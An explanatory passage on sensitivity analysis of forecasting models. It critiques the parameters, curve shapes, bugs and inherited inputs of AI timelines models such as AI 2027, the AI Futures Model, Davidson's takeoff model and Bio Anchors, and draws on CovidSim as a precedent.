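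One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. In the review by Saltelli and colleagues, fewer than one in ten papers had a clearly linear model, yet about a third relied on one-at-a-time tests. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that researchers use these tests partly because they are easy to interpret and a model is less likely to crash when only one input changes. But crashes are useful because they often reveal errors in the code.

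A modeller who cannot run the full variance-based analysis can still test the doubtful inputs together. Three inputs, each with a high and a low value, have only eight combinations.

### When fixing one number changes another

A parameter's meaning can depend on what the modeller holds fixed while changing it. This is true of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which forecasts how quickly AI will go from automating 20% of the cognitive tasks people are paid for to automating all of them. Epoch AI built a website for the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the site's sensitivity analysis as "superficial". A more thorough analysis would still have this problem.

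Two of the model's inputs describe how hard automation is. The training requirement, R, is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The FLOP gap is R divided by the requirement for 20% of tasks. A critic who read the code found that these two inputs determine the requirement for every other share of tasks. For example, the requirement for 5% of tasks is R / gap^(9.5/7).

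Suppose a user decides the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder than expected, but keeps the same view of the 20% level. To enter this, the user has to multiply both R and the gap by 1,000.

| Share of tasks automated | R = 10^36, gap = 10^4 | R = 10^39, gap = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

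The user said only that the hardest tasks are harder, but this change also makes the easy tasks easier in the model. The 20% level stays where it was, while the 5% level becomes about 12 times easier to reach. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI when it can automate 6% of tasks, and this now happens about two and a half years sooner.

The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% are fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, and the wake-up date then stays the same. Davidson objected that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% level, they are probably bunched more closely below it too. That is reasonable, and the original code could be right. But it is an assumption about the shape of the curve, and a user who moves two sliders has no way of knowing that they are also accepting it.

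The same problem affects one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This follows in the model because widening the gap while R stays fixed makes all the earlier tasks easier. In reality, whatever slows takeoff may also change other inputs. The critic widened the gap, made human and AI research labour harder to substitute for each other, and removed the option of trading training compute against the compute needed to run the AI. With those changes, a slower takeoff went with a later arrival.

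Before testing a parameter, the modeller should write down which other quantities change with it and which stay fixed. If the test does not answer the modeller's question, it is better to enter the requirement at each level as a separate input.

### A precedent from epidemiology

CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, helped move the British government towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. Researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity analysis of it in 2021. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the scenarios. The team chose 60 to test, using its own judgment and advice from the Imperial modellers.

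The team sorted the inputs into three groups (interventions, the disease and geography) and explored each group separately. Its sampling method started with a single value for every input and added more values only for the inputs where doing so changed the prediction most. This left 19 parameters for the final analysis, which used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

The latent period between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before isolating cases together accounted for about half the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. The latent period dominated only at the start of the epidemic, so the ranking depended on the date of the prediction. An AI risk model that gives probabilities for both 2030 and 2050 may likewise need a separate ranking for each.

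The input ranges also affected the result. When the inputs varied, the average number of deaths in the stricter scenario was almost double that from a single run at the default values. Relative to their averages, the predictions were about three times as uncertain as the inputs in that scenario and twice as uncertain in the other. Some of the ranges were somewhat arbitrary. The team set one at 20% either side of the default and acknowledged that it could just as well have chosen 15%.

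Even so, the actual number of deaths fell outside both scenarios' ranges. The team had fixed the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other. It had also fixed the numbers of intensive-care cases that would trigger and lift restrictions. The results were very sensitive to these settings, but the settings accounted for none of the measured variance because they were not varied within a scenario. The finding that three parameters explain most of the uncertainty therefore holds only with those settings fixed, just as G explains all of it once g is fixed.

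### Ranking by influence and weak support

The inputs that urgently need fixing are those with high influence on the result and weak support, which fall in the "danger zone" of van der Sluijs and colleagues' diagram. In the energy model, the three parameters closest to that zone were structural change in the economy, population, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without any change in prices. Influence alone is a poor guide because a well-measured input can dominate the variance when the world itself is unpredictable, and in that case the wide output is correct.

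A simple way to turn the diagram into a ranking is to multiply the two measures:

priority = total index × (1 − strength)

Strength is the pedigree score from the previous section, and a placeholder scores 0. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Class | Total index | Strength | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute required | Guessed | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Delay before deployment | Placeholder | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
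| Growth of computing power | Measured | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Lifetime of a chip | Placeholder | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Growth in computing power has the most influence on the result but ranks third because the evidence for it is good. The deployment delay ranks second, despite having less than half as much influence, because nobody has estimated it.

Small differences in priority mean little. In the energy study, most average strength scores fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so it was hard to separate the parameters by strength. PBL also doubts whether the method suits complicated calculations with many parameters, although it adds that perhaps no method does. For a large model, it makes sense to screen the inputs first and score only those that pass.

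A number without a range has a total index of zero, so the formula would put it at the bottom of the list, but it should stay at the top until someone has tested it. The test of a placeholder should use the widest range that anyone could seriously defend. This may exaggerate the placeholder's influence, but the only downside is that the team asks an expert about a number that turns out not to matter.

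## Checking the curve shape in AI timelines models

A trend forecast also depends on the shape of its curve, which is rarely listed as a separate parameter. The shape can change the forecast date more than any measured input does, and a single constant may control the shape. The AI 2027 timelines model is the best-documented case. Critics publicly criticized its code in detail, and within nine months the forecasters had responded, corrected the model and replaced it.

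The model has two methods. The first starts from RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use the curve fitted to them. The second extends METR's time-horizon trend. Most of the argument about curve shape concerns this second method, which Lifland gave less weight than the first.

### The time-horizon method

Lifland and Jurkovic start with a time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of tasks that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two years.

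The model uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9. The 4.5 months was chosen by judgment from between two METR measurements, 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. Finally, it shortens the remaining time because AI is expected to speed up AI research.

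The forecasters also had to judge whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, with every doubling taking equally long; 45% that it would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before; and 10% that it would be subexponential, with each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The write-up gives reasons for expecting some acceleration, but it doesn't explain why the reduction per doubling should be 10%, and the simulation used that figure without a range. An illustrative graph on the AI 2027 website used 15%. In the later AI Futures Model, the 10% reduction corresponds to a doubling difficulty growth factor, d, of 0.9.

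Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. The superexponential curve is one reason.

### A curve with a deadline

If the first doubling takes T0 months, the second takes T0 × d and the third T0 × d². The time for n doublings is

T0 × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T0 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds

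T0 / (1 − d)

With T0 = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the doubling times add up to a limit of 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the curve therefore passes every possible threshold before January 2029. The starting horizon and the threshold determine how many doublings are needed, but neither affects the limit. When titotal used the equation to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was −2542 − 11372i, a complex number with no meaning as a length of time.

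We can calculate the effect on the two forecasters' thresholds if we leave out the research speedup and the smaller adjustments. The model uses working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so the lower threshold of 1.5 months is 250 hours and the higher threshold of 10 years is 20,000 hours. From 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach the lower threshold and about 16.3 to reach the higher one.

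| d | Limit (months) | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 36 | 51 |
| 1 (exponential) | None | 45 | 73 |
| 1.1 (subexponential) | None | 71 | 168 |

On the exponential curve, choosing Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's delays arrival by 28 months. With d at 0.9, the delay is less than 8 months. Changing the curve therefore removes most of the difference between their arrival dates, and a reader who saw two forecasters with very different thresholds agree on 2027 could easily mistake that agreement for robustness.

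The 80% interval for T0 was 2.5 to 9 months, so by the same formula, most superexponential runs reached infinity between 25 and 90 months after the start, before accounting for any research speedup. Peter Johnson, a critic whose comments led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025, argued that these runs effectively fixed the median, since they made up 40–45% of the total. Lifland disagreed that the overall conclusion would have changed much. But with the other parameters at their medians, the superexponential version gives January 2027 and the exponential version September 2028.

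titotal called the 10% one of the most influential parameters in the model. Yet when Lifland gave it a range in May 2025, the median moved by only one month. These two findings are compatible. A range centred near the old value adds fast runs as well as slow ones, and they roughly cancel at the median. To find out how much the central value matters, a modeller has to move the centre of the range, as the table above does. In the example, changing d from 0.9 to 0.95 delays the 10-year horizon by 14 months.

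### The 15-nanosecond test

A Reddit user tested the published code by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

This is an extreme-value test, as described in the previous section, and it adds nearly 36 doublings. On the exponential curve, a 1.5-month horizon would arrive after 206 months instead of 45. On the superexponential curve, with d at 0.9, it would arrive after 45 months instead of 29. The later doublings on that curve take almost no time, so an AI that could barely do anything would become a superhuman coder in under four years.

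Lifland first defended the results, pointing out that the medians did change, and then agreed that the behaviour at very low horizons was unreasonable. In a longer reply, the forecasters argued that the tester, who had lowered only the horizon, should also have raised the present doubling time to shift the whole curve to the right. They reasoned that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so if doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a shorter horizon must be at an earlier, slower part of the curve.

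A realistic correction shows more clearly how lowering only the starting horizon differs from shifting the whole curve. Suppose METR had found that the horizon was really 7.5 minutes, one doubling lower. If we lower only the start and leave T0 at 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 1.5 months after 31 months. If we shift the curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 months and the remaining doublings take 29 months, as before, for a total of 34. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the shifted curve has a first doubling of about 16 years and a limit 163 years away.

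The reply is right that T0 should change when the starting horizon does, but the published code did not make this change, so anyone who updated the horizon had to know to update T0 too. The reply also does not fix the main problem, which is that the limit of the original curve still comes from T0 and the unexplained 10%.

### Arguments for and against acceleration

One of the write-up's reasons for expecting superexponential growth was that METR's trend had recently sped up. titotal replied that there were few data points, and that the speedup could just as well be a new, faster exponential trend or a temporary boost. METR itself had said the speedup might be a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent. The forecasters later agreed that the speedup was weak evidence. Johnson added that the speedup might be counted twice, because the model had a separate component for AI speeding up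 research.

Another reason was the shrinking delay between training and release, which the write-up took as a sign of acceleration. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after about one. titotal pointed out that this suggests the opposite, because if the older models existed long before their release dates, progress since then has taken longer than those dates imply. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

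The more serious disagreement is about long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. With d at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less progress than the one before, so the later doubling takes about 60% as much as the earlier one. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which learn from examples. An amateur can often finish a week's coding job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs experience, and there are far fewer examples of such jobs. The forecasters later answered that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does. Neither side measured how the difficulty changes from one doubling to the next, which is what the 10% describes.

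Only one argument requires the curve to reach infinity. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters doubted this argument in their original write-up because METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, and its success rate may keep falling as tasks get longer even if it beats every human. They later endorsed the argument, on the understanding that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how difficult the tasks are in themselves.

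Even if this argument is correct, it doesn't determine when the curve reaches infinity. With a T0 of 4.5 months and a d of 0.99, that happens after 450 months, and the curve looks almost exponential for the next few years. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until just before that point, though they consider this unlikely. They now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. But Lifland's estimates of the difficulty of each doubling, made without seeing what they implied for the curve, suggested that the 10% rule makes growth speed up too much at short horizons. So the arguments give some support to a d below 1, but very little to 0.9 in particular.

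The historical data can't determine the value either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements, and they fit about equally well. One was the AI 2027 type of curve, with a T0 of 4.6 months and a d of about 0.916, which reaches infinity by 2030. The other also speeds up but never reaches infinity, and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. With 11 data points, METR had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential. A reviewer can check any extrapolation the same way, by fitting a second plausible curve and comparing the dates. If the fits are equally good but the dates are years apart, the choice of curve is a judgment and belongs in the inventory as a guess.

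### The interpolation bug

The model's other source of acceleration was AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic research, the part of the code with the bug mentioned earlier. With Lifland's median values, the multiplier goes from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the end, and the code has to fill in the values between. If p is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the code used

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^p

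Lifland had meant to interpolate the speedup itself, which is the multiplier minus 1:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^p

| Fraction of the way, p | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas give the same values at both ends of the curve, so checking the inputs would not have caught the error. The model averages the speedup multiplier with a fixed 1 for computing power, which the speedup doesn't affect. At the halfway point, overall progress therefore ran at 2.03 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.43 times.

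titotal found the problem by running the simulation backwards, a test that forecasters call a backcast. With Jurkovic's parameters, the multiplier for 2022 came out at about 0.6. A value below 1 means that researchers would have worked faster without any AI tools, which contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. titotal blamed an unjustified equation. The forecasters later traced the result to the missing subtraction, and admitted that they would have found it if they had run a backcast before publication.

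Fixing the bug also reversed which curve looked better when compared with past time horizons. In the original code, the exponential curve matched them fairly well and the superexponential one badly. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted much better, while the exponential one fitted the earliest models worse. The forecasters said the good fit was largely luck, and they put little weight on the oldest data points, which come from a different set of tasks. A backcast like this is still useful for finding errors.

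### What the corrections changed

Lifland's May 2025 revision, made before the bug came to light, reported the effect of each change on the median of the time-horizon method.

| Change | Effect on Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Treating software research as increasingly difficult | 13 months later |
| Letting superexponential growth begin partway through a run | 5 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
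| Adding a range to the 10% | 1 month later |
| Raising software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| New schedules for labour and for computing power | No change |

The effects don't add up exactly, partly because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 random runs. Together they moved the median 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the interpolation bug then moved it another nine months, to November 2029. Only those nine months come directly from a mistake that titotal found. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

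The forecasters described a revision of this size as normal in a young field and argued that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. They also pointed out that 30% is still a substantial probability. This defence is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether 2027 is possible, but it is less helpful to someone who relied on the median, which moved by more than two years without any new evidence about AI.

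The change to the curve was a smaller improvement than it looks. Under the new rules, only 25% of runs were superexponential from the start, but about 90% eventually became superexponential, at a horizon drawn at random from a schedule. This fits the idea that long tasks make acceleration more likely. titotal objected that this idea was the only argument left for the new rule and did not justify a delayed start.

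### The same parameter in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters released the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. As in the earlier model, time horizon grows with effective compute rather than directly with calendar time, so slower growth in computing power delays each doubling. The curve has the same form as before, but d now has a range of values with a median of 0.92. The forecasters rejected a value as low as 0.7 because it fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive.

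With median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder was December 2031, almost five years later than the old superexponential version's date of January 2027. The forecasters attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI research automation, and about one year each to slower growth in labour and computing power, the addition of computing power for experiments, and updated parameter values. They said that changes to the modelling had moved their views more than new evidence had.

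The new model still depended heavily on the growth factor d, one of its 33 parameters. Kwa, who built the simpler alternative, reported in METR's write-up that changing d alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the value of d, and left both the time horizon and d out of the simpler model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, ran a similar test. Replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030.

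That test shows that someone who expects acceleration can get almost the same date as someone who extends the recent fast trend. The two would still disagree strongly about what to expect if the fast trend ended.

A second curve, the logistic curve with the 105% ceiling that Kwa questioned, controls how much coding AI has automated. The forecasters chose a ceiling above 100% because a curve that levels off at exactly 100% never reaches it, so people would always remain better at some coding tasks. That justifies a ceiling above 100% but gives no reason to choose 105% over 101% or 110%.

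The time horizon set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, so the ceiling affected only how automation built up along the way. The ceiling matters more if the modeller works forward from today's speedup. Suppose that coding is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, that the speedup minus 1 is doubling every five months, and that the speedup equals 1 / (1 − share automated), as in Kwa's model. If effective compute grows steadily, the logistic curve reaches 100% after about 34 months with a ceiling of 101%, 23 months with 105%, and 20 months with 110%. The real model has more parts, so these figures are not its forecasts, but the differences between them are a good reason to test the ceiling.

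### New anchors and the guesses they need

The forecasters began revising the model every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, citing METR's revised measurements and newly tested models. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling times are supported by data, but the new horizon is a judgment about what one model's performance means.

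By August, the forecasters had concluded that the time horizon was not enough by itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about superexponential growth, so their predictions can differ vastly. The update therefore added two other ways to set the effective compute required, coding uplift and revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

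Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, and calculates when the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20x. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

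| Change to one of Kokotajlo's values | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 33 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 |
| Final uplift 32x | 25 |

Every alternative in the table comes from evidence that the forecasters considered. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, implying a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo then chose 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The 32x is the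 full model's median, which the forecasters lowered because the model leaves out some of the ways AI can be inefficient at coding tasks.

The new anchor reduces the problem of choosing a threshold. Raising the final uplift from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, whereas thresholds for the time horizon had differed by a factor of 80. But the present uplift is now a major uncertainty, and much of the evidence for it comes from employees' impressions of their own productivity. The estimated doubling time may still be about right if staff overestimate their uplift by a constant proportion, but the estimated trend is too steep if that proportion is growing.

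Revenue is easier to observe. The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points, and scores currently rise by about 15 points a year, which implies roughly tenfold annual growth. The forecasters set the present growth rate at 5x to 7x a year because they expect a slowdown. They must also guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. The method leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, except where the forecasters adjust for them by intuition.

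Kokotajlo noticed that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because one person supplied the guesses for all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

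### The doubling time METR measured

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

| Date | Doubling time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Assumed by Lifland and Jurkovic |
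| December 2025 | 5.5 months | Assumed in the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | 4 and 4.5 months | Assumed by Kokotajlo and by Lifland |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | Measured by METR |

The measured doubling time is shorter than every central assumption in the table, though well within the original range. The December model had moved in the wrong direction. On the simple curve with a d of 0.92, a starting doubling time (T0) of 5.5 months puts the limit 69 months away, and a T0 of 3.6 months puts it 45 months away. A modeller who updates T0 should also update the starting horizon, for the reason the forecasters gave in their reply to the 15-nanosecond test.

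The measurement is much weaker evidence about the curve's shape. METR's 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so 27 hours is nearly five doublings in 20 months. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the exponential curve takes about 21 months to grow that much, and the curve with d at 0.9 takes about 18. The actual time falls between the two, and the change of tasks could easily account for a gap this small. The two curves differ greatly only at longer horizons, where METR has less data.

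AI can also shorten the doubling time by speeding up research, an effect the model treats separately from d. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If, as an extreme case, AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast everywhere throughout the period, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would have been 6.1 months without AI. Someone who lowered d to match the faster trend and also raised the research speedup would count the same acceleration twice.

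The forecasters responded to METR's estimate within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now think that a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI. Applying the same 80% across that range would put AI's contribution between roughly 1.2x and 2.5x.

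The 1.7 that moved the forecast is inherited from a clear source, and the estimate behind it has a published range, which the old 10% lacked. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody outside the two organisations can fully check the number.

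## Checking inherited and little-researched inputs in compute forecasts

Compute models depend on estimates of how much effective compute advanced AI will require and how fast the available amount grows. Ajeya Cotra estimated both in the 2020 Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors), and later modellers reused several of its values. Six years of data are now enough to check some of them.

### From a compute requirement to a date

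Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, began with the compute it would take to train transformative AI using the algorithms of 2020. The main method starts from the human brain:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the AI uses for each second of thinking. Cotra put it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times the report's central estimate for the brain. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of thinking that go into each piece of training data. It differs from METR's time horizon. N is the number of pieces of data, which rises with the size of the AI.

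Cotra considered any horizon length from one second to several years plausible, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement runs from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. A year has about 30 million seconds, so horizon length alone can produce that whole range. Cotra also used three other anchors: the size of the human genome, the computation a brain does in one lifetime, and the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution. Cotra then weighted all these estimates and combined them into a single distribution.

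Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck for AI. The forecast date is therefore the year in which a developer can afford the required amount, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the calculation is

years = log₁₀(requirement / present compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 10^12 times higher, so tenfold yearly growth would reach it in 12 years. Cotra expected much slower growth. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

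### The input with the least research

Most of the debate was about the anchors. The evolution anchor, at around 10^45 FLOP, was easy to criticize because nematode worms did nearly all of the computation it counts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted all the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make them irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated Moore's Law, the long-running growth in computing power per chip.

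Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that the anchors had mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a model that keeps only the brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. Alexander instead blamed the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model.

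The main source for that rate was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had halving times of 13 to 36 months from an older study of six other fields. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. Epoch AI later estimated 200% a year, or a threefold annual gain.

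The next table shows how much this input affects the date. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. Dividing that by 1.3x for algorithmic progress leaves about 2.8x for physical compute, which stays fixed in every row.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Halving time | Yearly gain | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | About 2.5 years | 1.3x | 21.6 |
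| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 16 months | 1.7x | 18.0 |
| The fastest rate Cotra had | 13 months | 1.9x | 16.7 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 7.6 months | 3x | 13.1 |

Cotra's downward adjustment added 3.6 years, and the choice of source added another five. Alexander attributes the five years to measured progress varying about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the savings, while developers at the frontier still had many left to find.

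An error in a growth rate shifts the forecast date far more than an error of the same size in the requirement, because it applies again every year. The threefold gain is 2.3 times the assumed 1.3x. If Cotra had made the requirement 2.3 times too high, the date would have been about eight months late at 3.6x growth. The same factor in the growth rate shifts the date by eight and a half years.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that Bio Anchors used single values rather than ranges for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra did supply conservative and aggressive versions and let readers change the inputs. But a formal sensitivity analysis of the main forecast would have attributed none of the uncertainty to the algorithmic rate, because that rate was fixed.

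### Two sets of growth figures

Alexander credits the growth comparison to John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 report card on Davidson's takeoff model. Alexander gives expected growth as 3.6x and observed growth as 10.7x, but Crox gives about 2.5x and about 12x.

| Yearly growth | Expected (Alexander) | Observed (Alexander) | Expected (Crox) | Observed (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 1.9x | 4x to 5x |
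| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 2.5x | About 12x |
| Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 11.1 |

The 2.8x comes from the division above, and the 1.9x follows from the settings Crox lists for Davidson's original model. Alexander gives 3.6 as both the expected growth in effective compute and the observed growth in physical compute, so it is easy to quote for the wrong quantity.

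The observed figures give nearly the same date, but the expected figures give dates almost nine years apart, so the size and cause of the forecasting error depend on whose figures are used. On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and observed growth (measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up). On Crox's, they account for only a little over half, because Davidson's model also badly underestimated physical compute. Algorithmic progress is the largest growth error in both cases, but the claim that one parameter ruined the forecast fits Alexander's figures better.

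Neither expected rate should be read as a constant. At 3.6x a year from mid-2020, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. The gap probably arises because, in Bio Anchors, spending almost levels off once a training run costs about $200 billion. After that, hardware and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years and spending grows 3% a year, so effective compute grows only 1.8x a year. About 13 years of growth at 3.6x, followed by growth at 1.8x, would reach twelve orders of magnitude in 2052. A reviewer who copies a single growth rate from a model can easily miss such a slowdown.

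### What Davidson's model inherited

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added to Bio Anchors a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and economic growth before it can automate everything. The report also reused some input values from Bio Anchors.

| Input | Value | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | Median of about 10^36 FLOP | Inherited from Bio Anchors, with adjustments |
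| Doubling time for algorithms | 2.5 years | Inherited from Bio Anchors |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending | Fitted, using the inherited doubling time |
| FLOP gap | 10,000 | Guessed by Davidson |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings of computing per dollar per doubling of cumulative spending | Fitted to historical data |

Davidson took the compute requirement from Cotra's best-guess distribution and raised it tenfold, because automating all cognitive tasks is more demanding than transforming the economy. Davidson also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AI needs more compute than evolution used.

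Davidson acknowledged that most measurements in particular fields put the doubling time at one to two years, but followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for advanced AI. Davidson also wrote that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years, so a reader in 2023 could have found both the weak input and its approximate effect. Davidson had used the inherited doubling time to fit the returns to software research as well, so anyone who replaced it would also have had to re-estimate the 1.25.

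The FLOP gap is Davidson's own guess from several weak clues. It is the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks divided by the compute needed to automate 20% of them. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude, and the relation between brain size and intelligence suggested about two. The gap could exceed five if full automation needs training on much longer tasks than partial automation does. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

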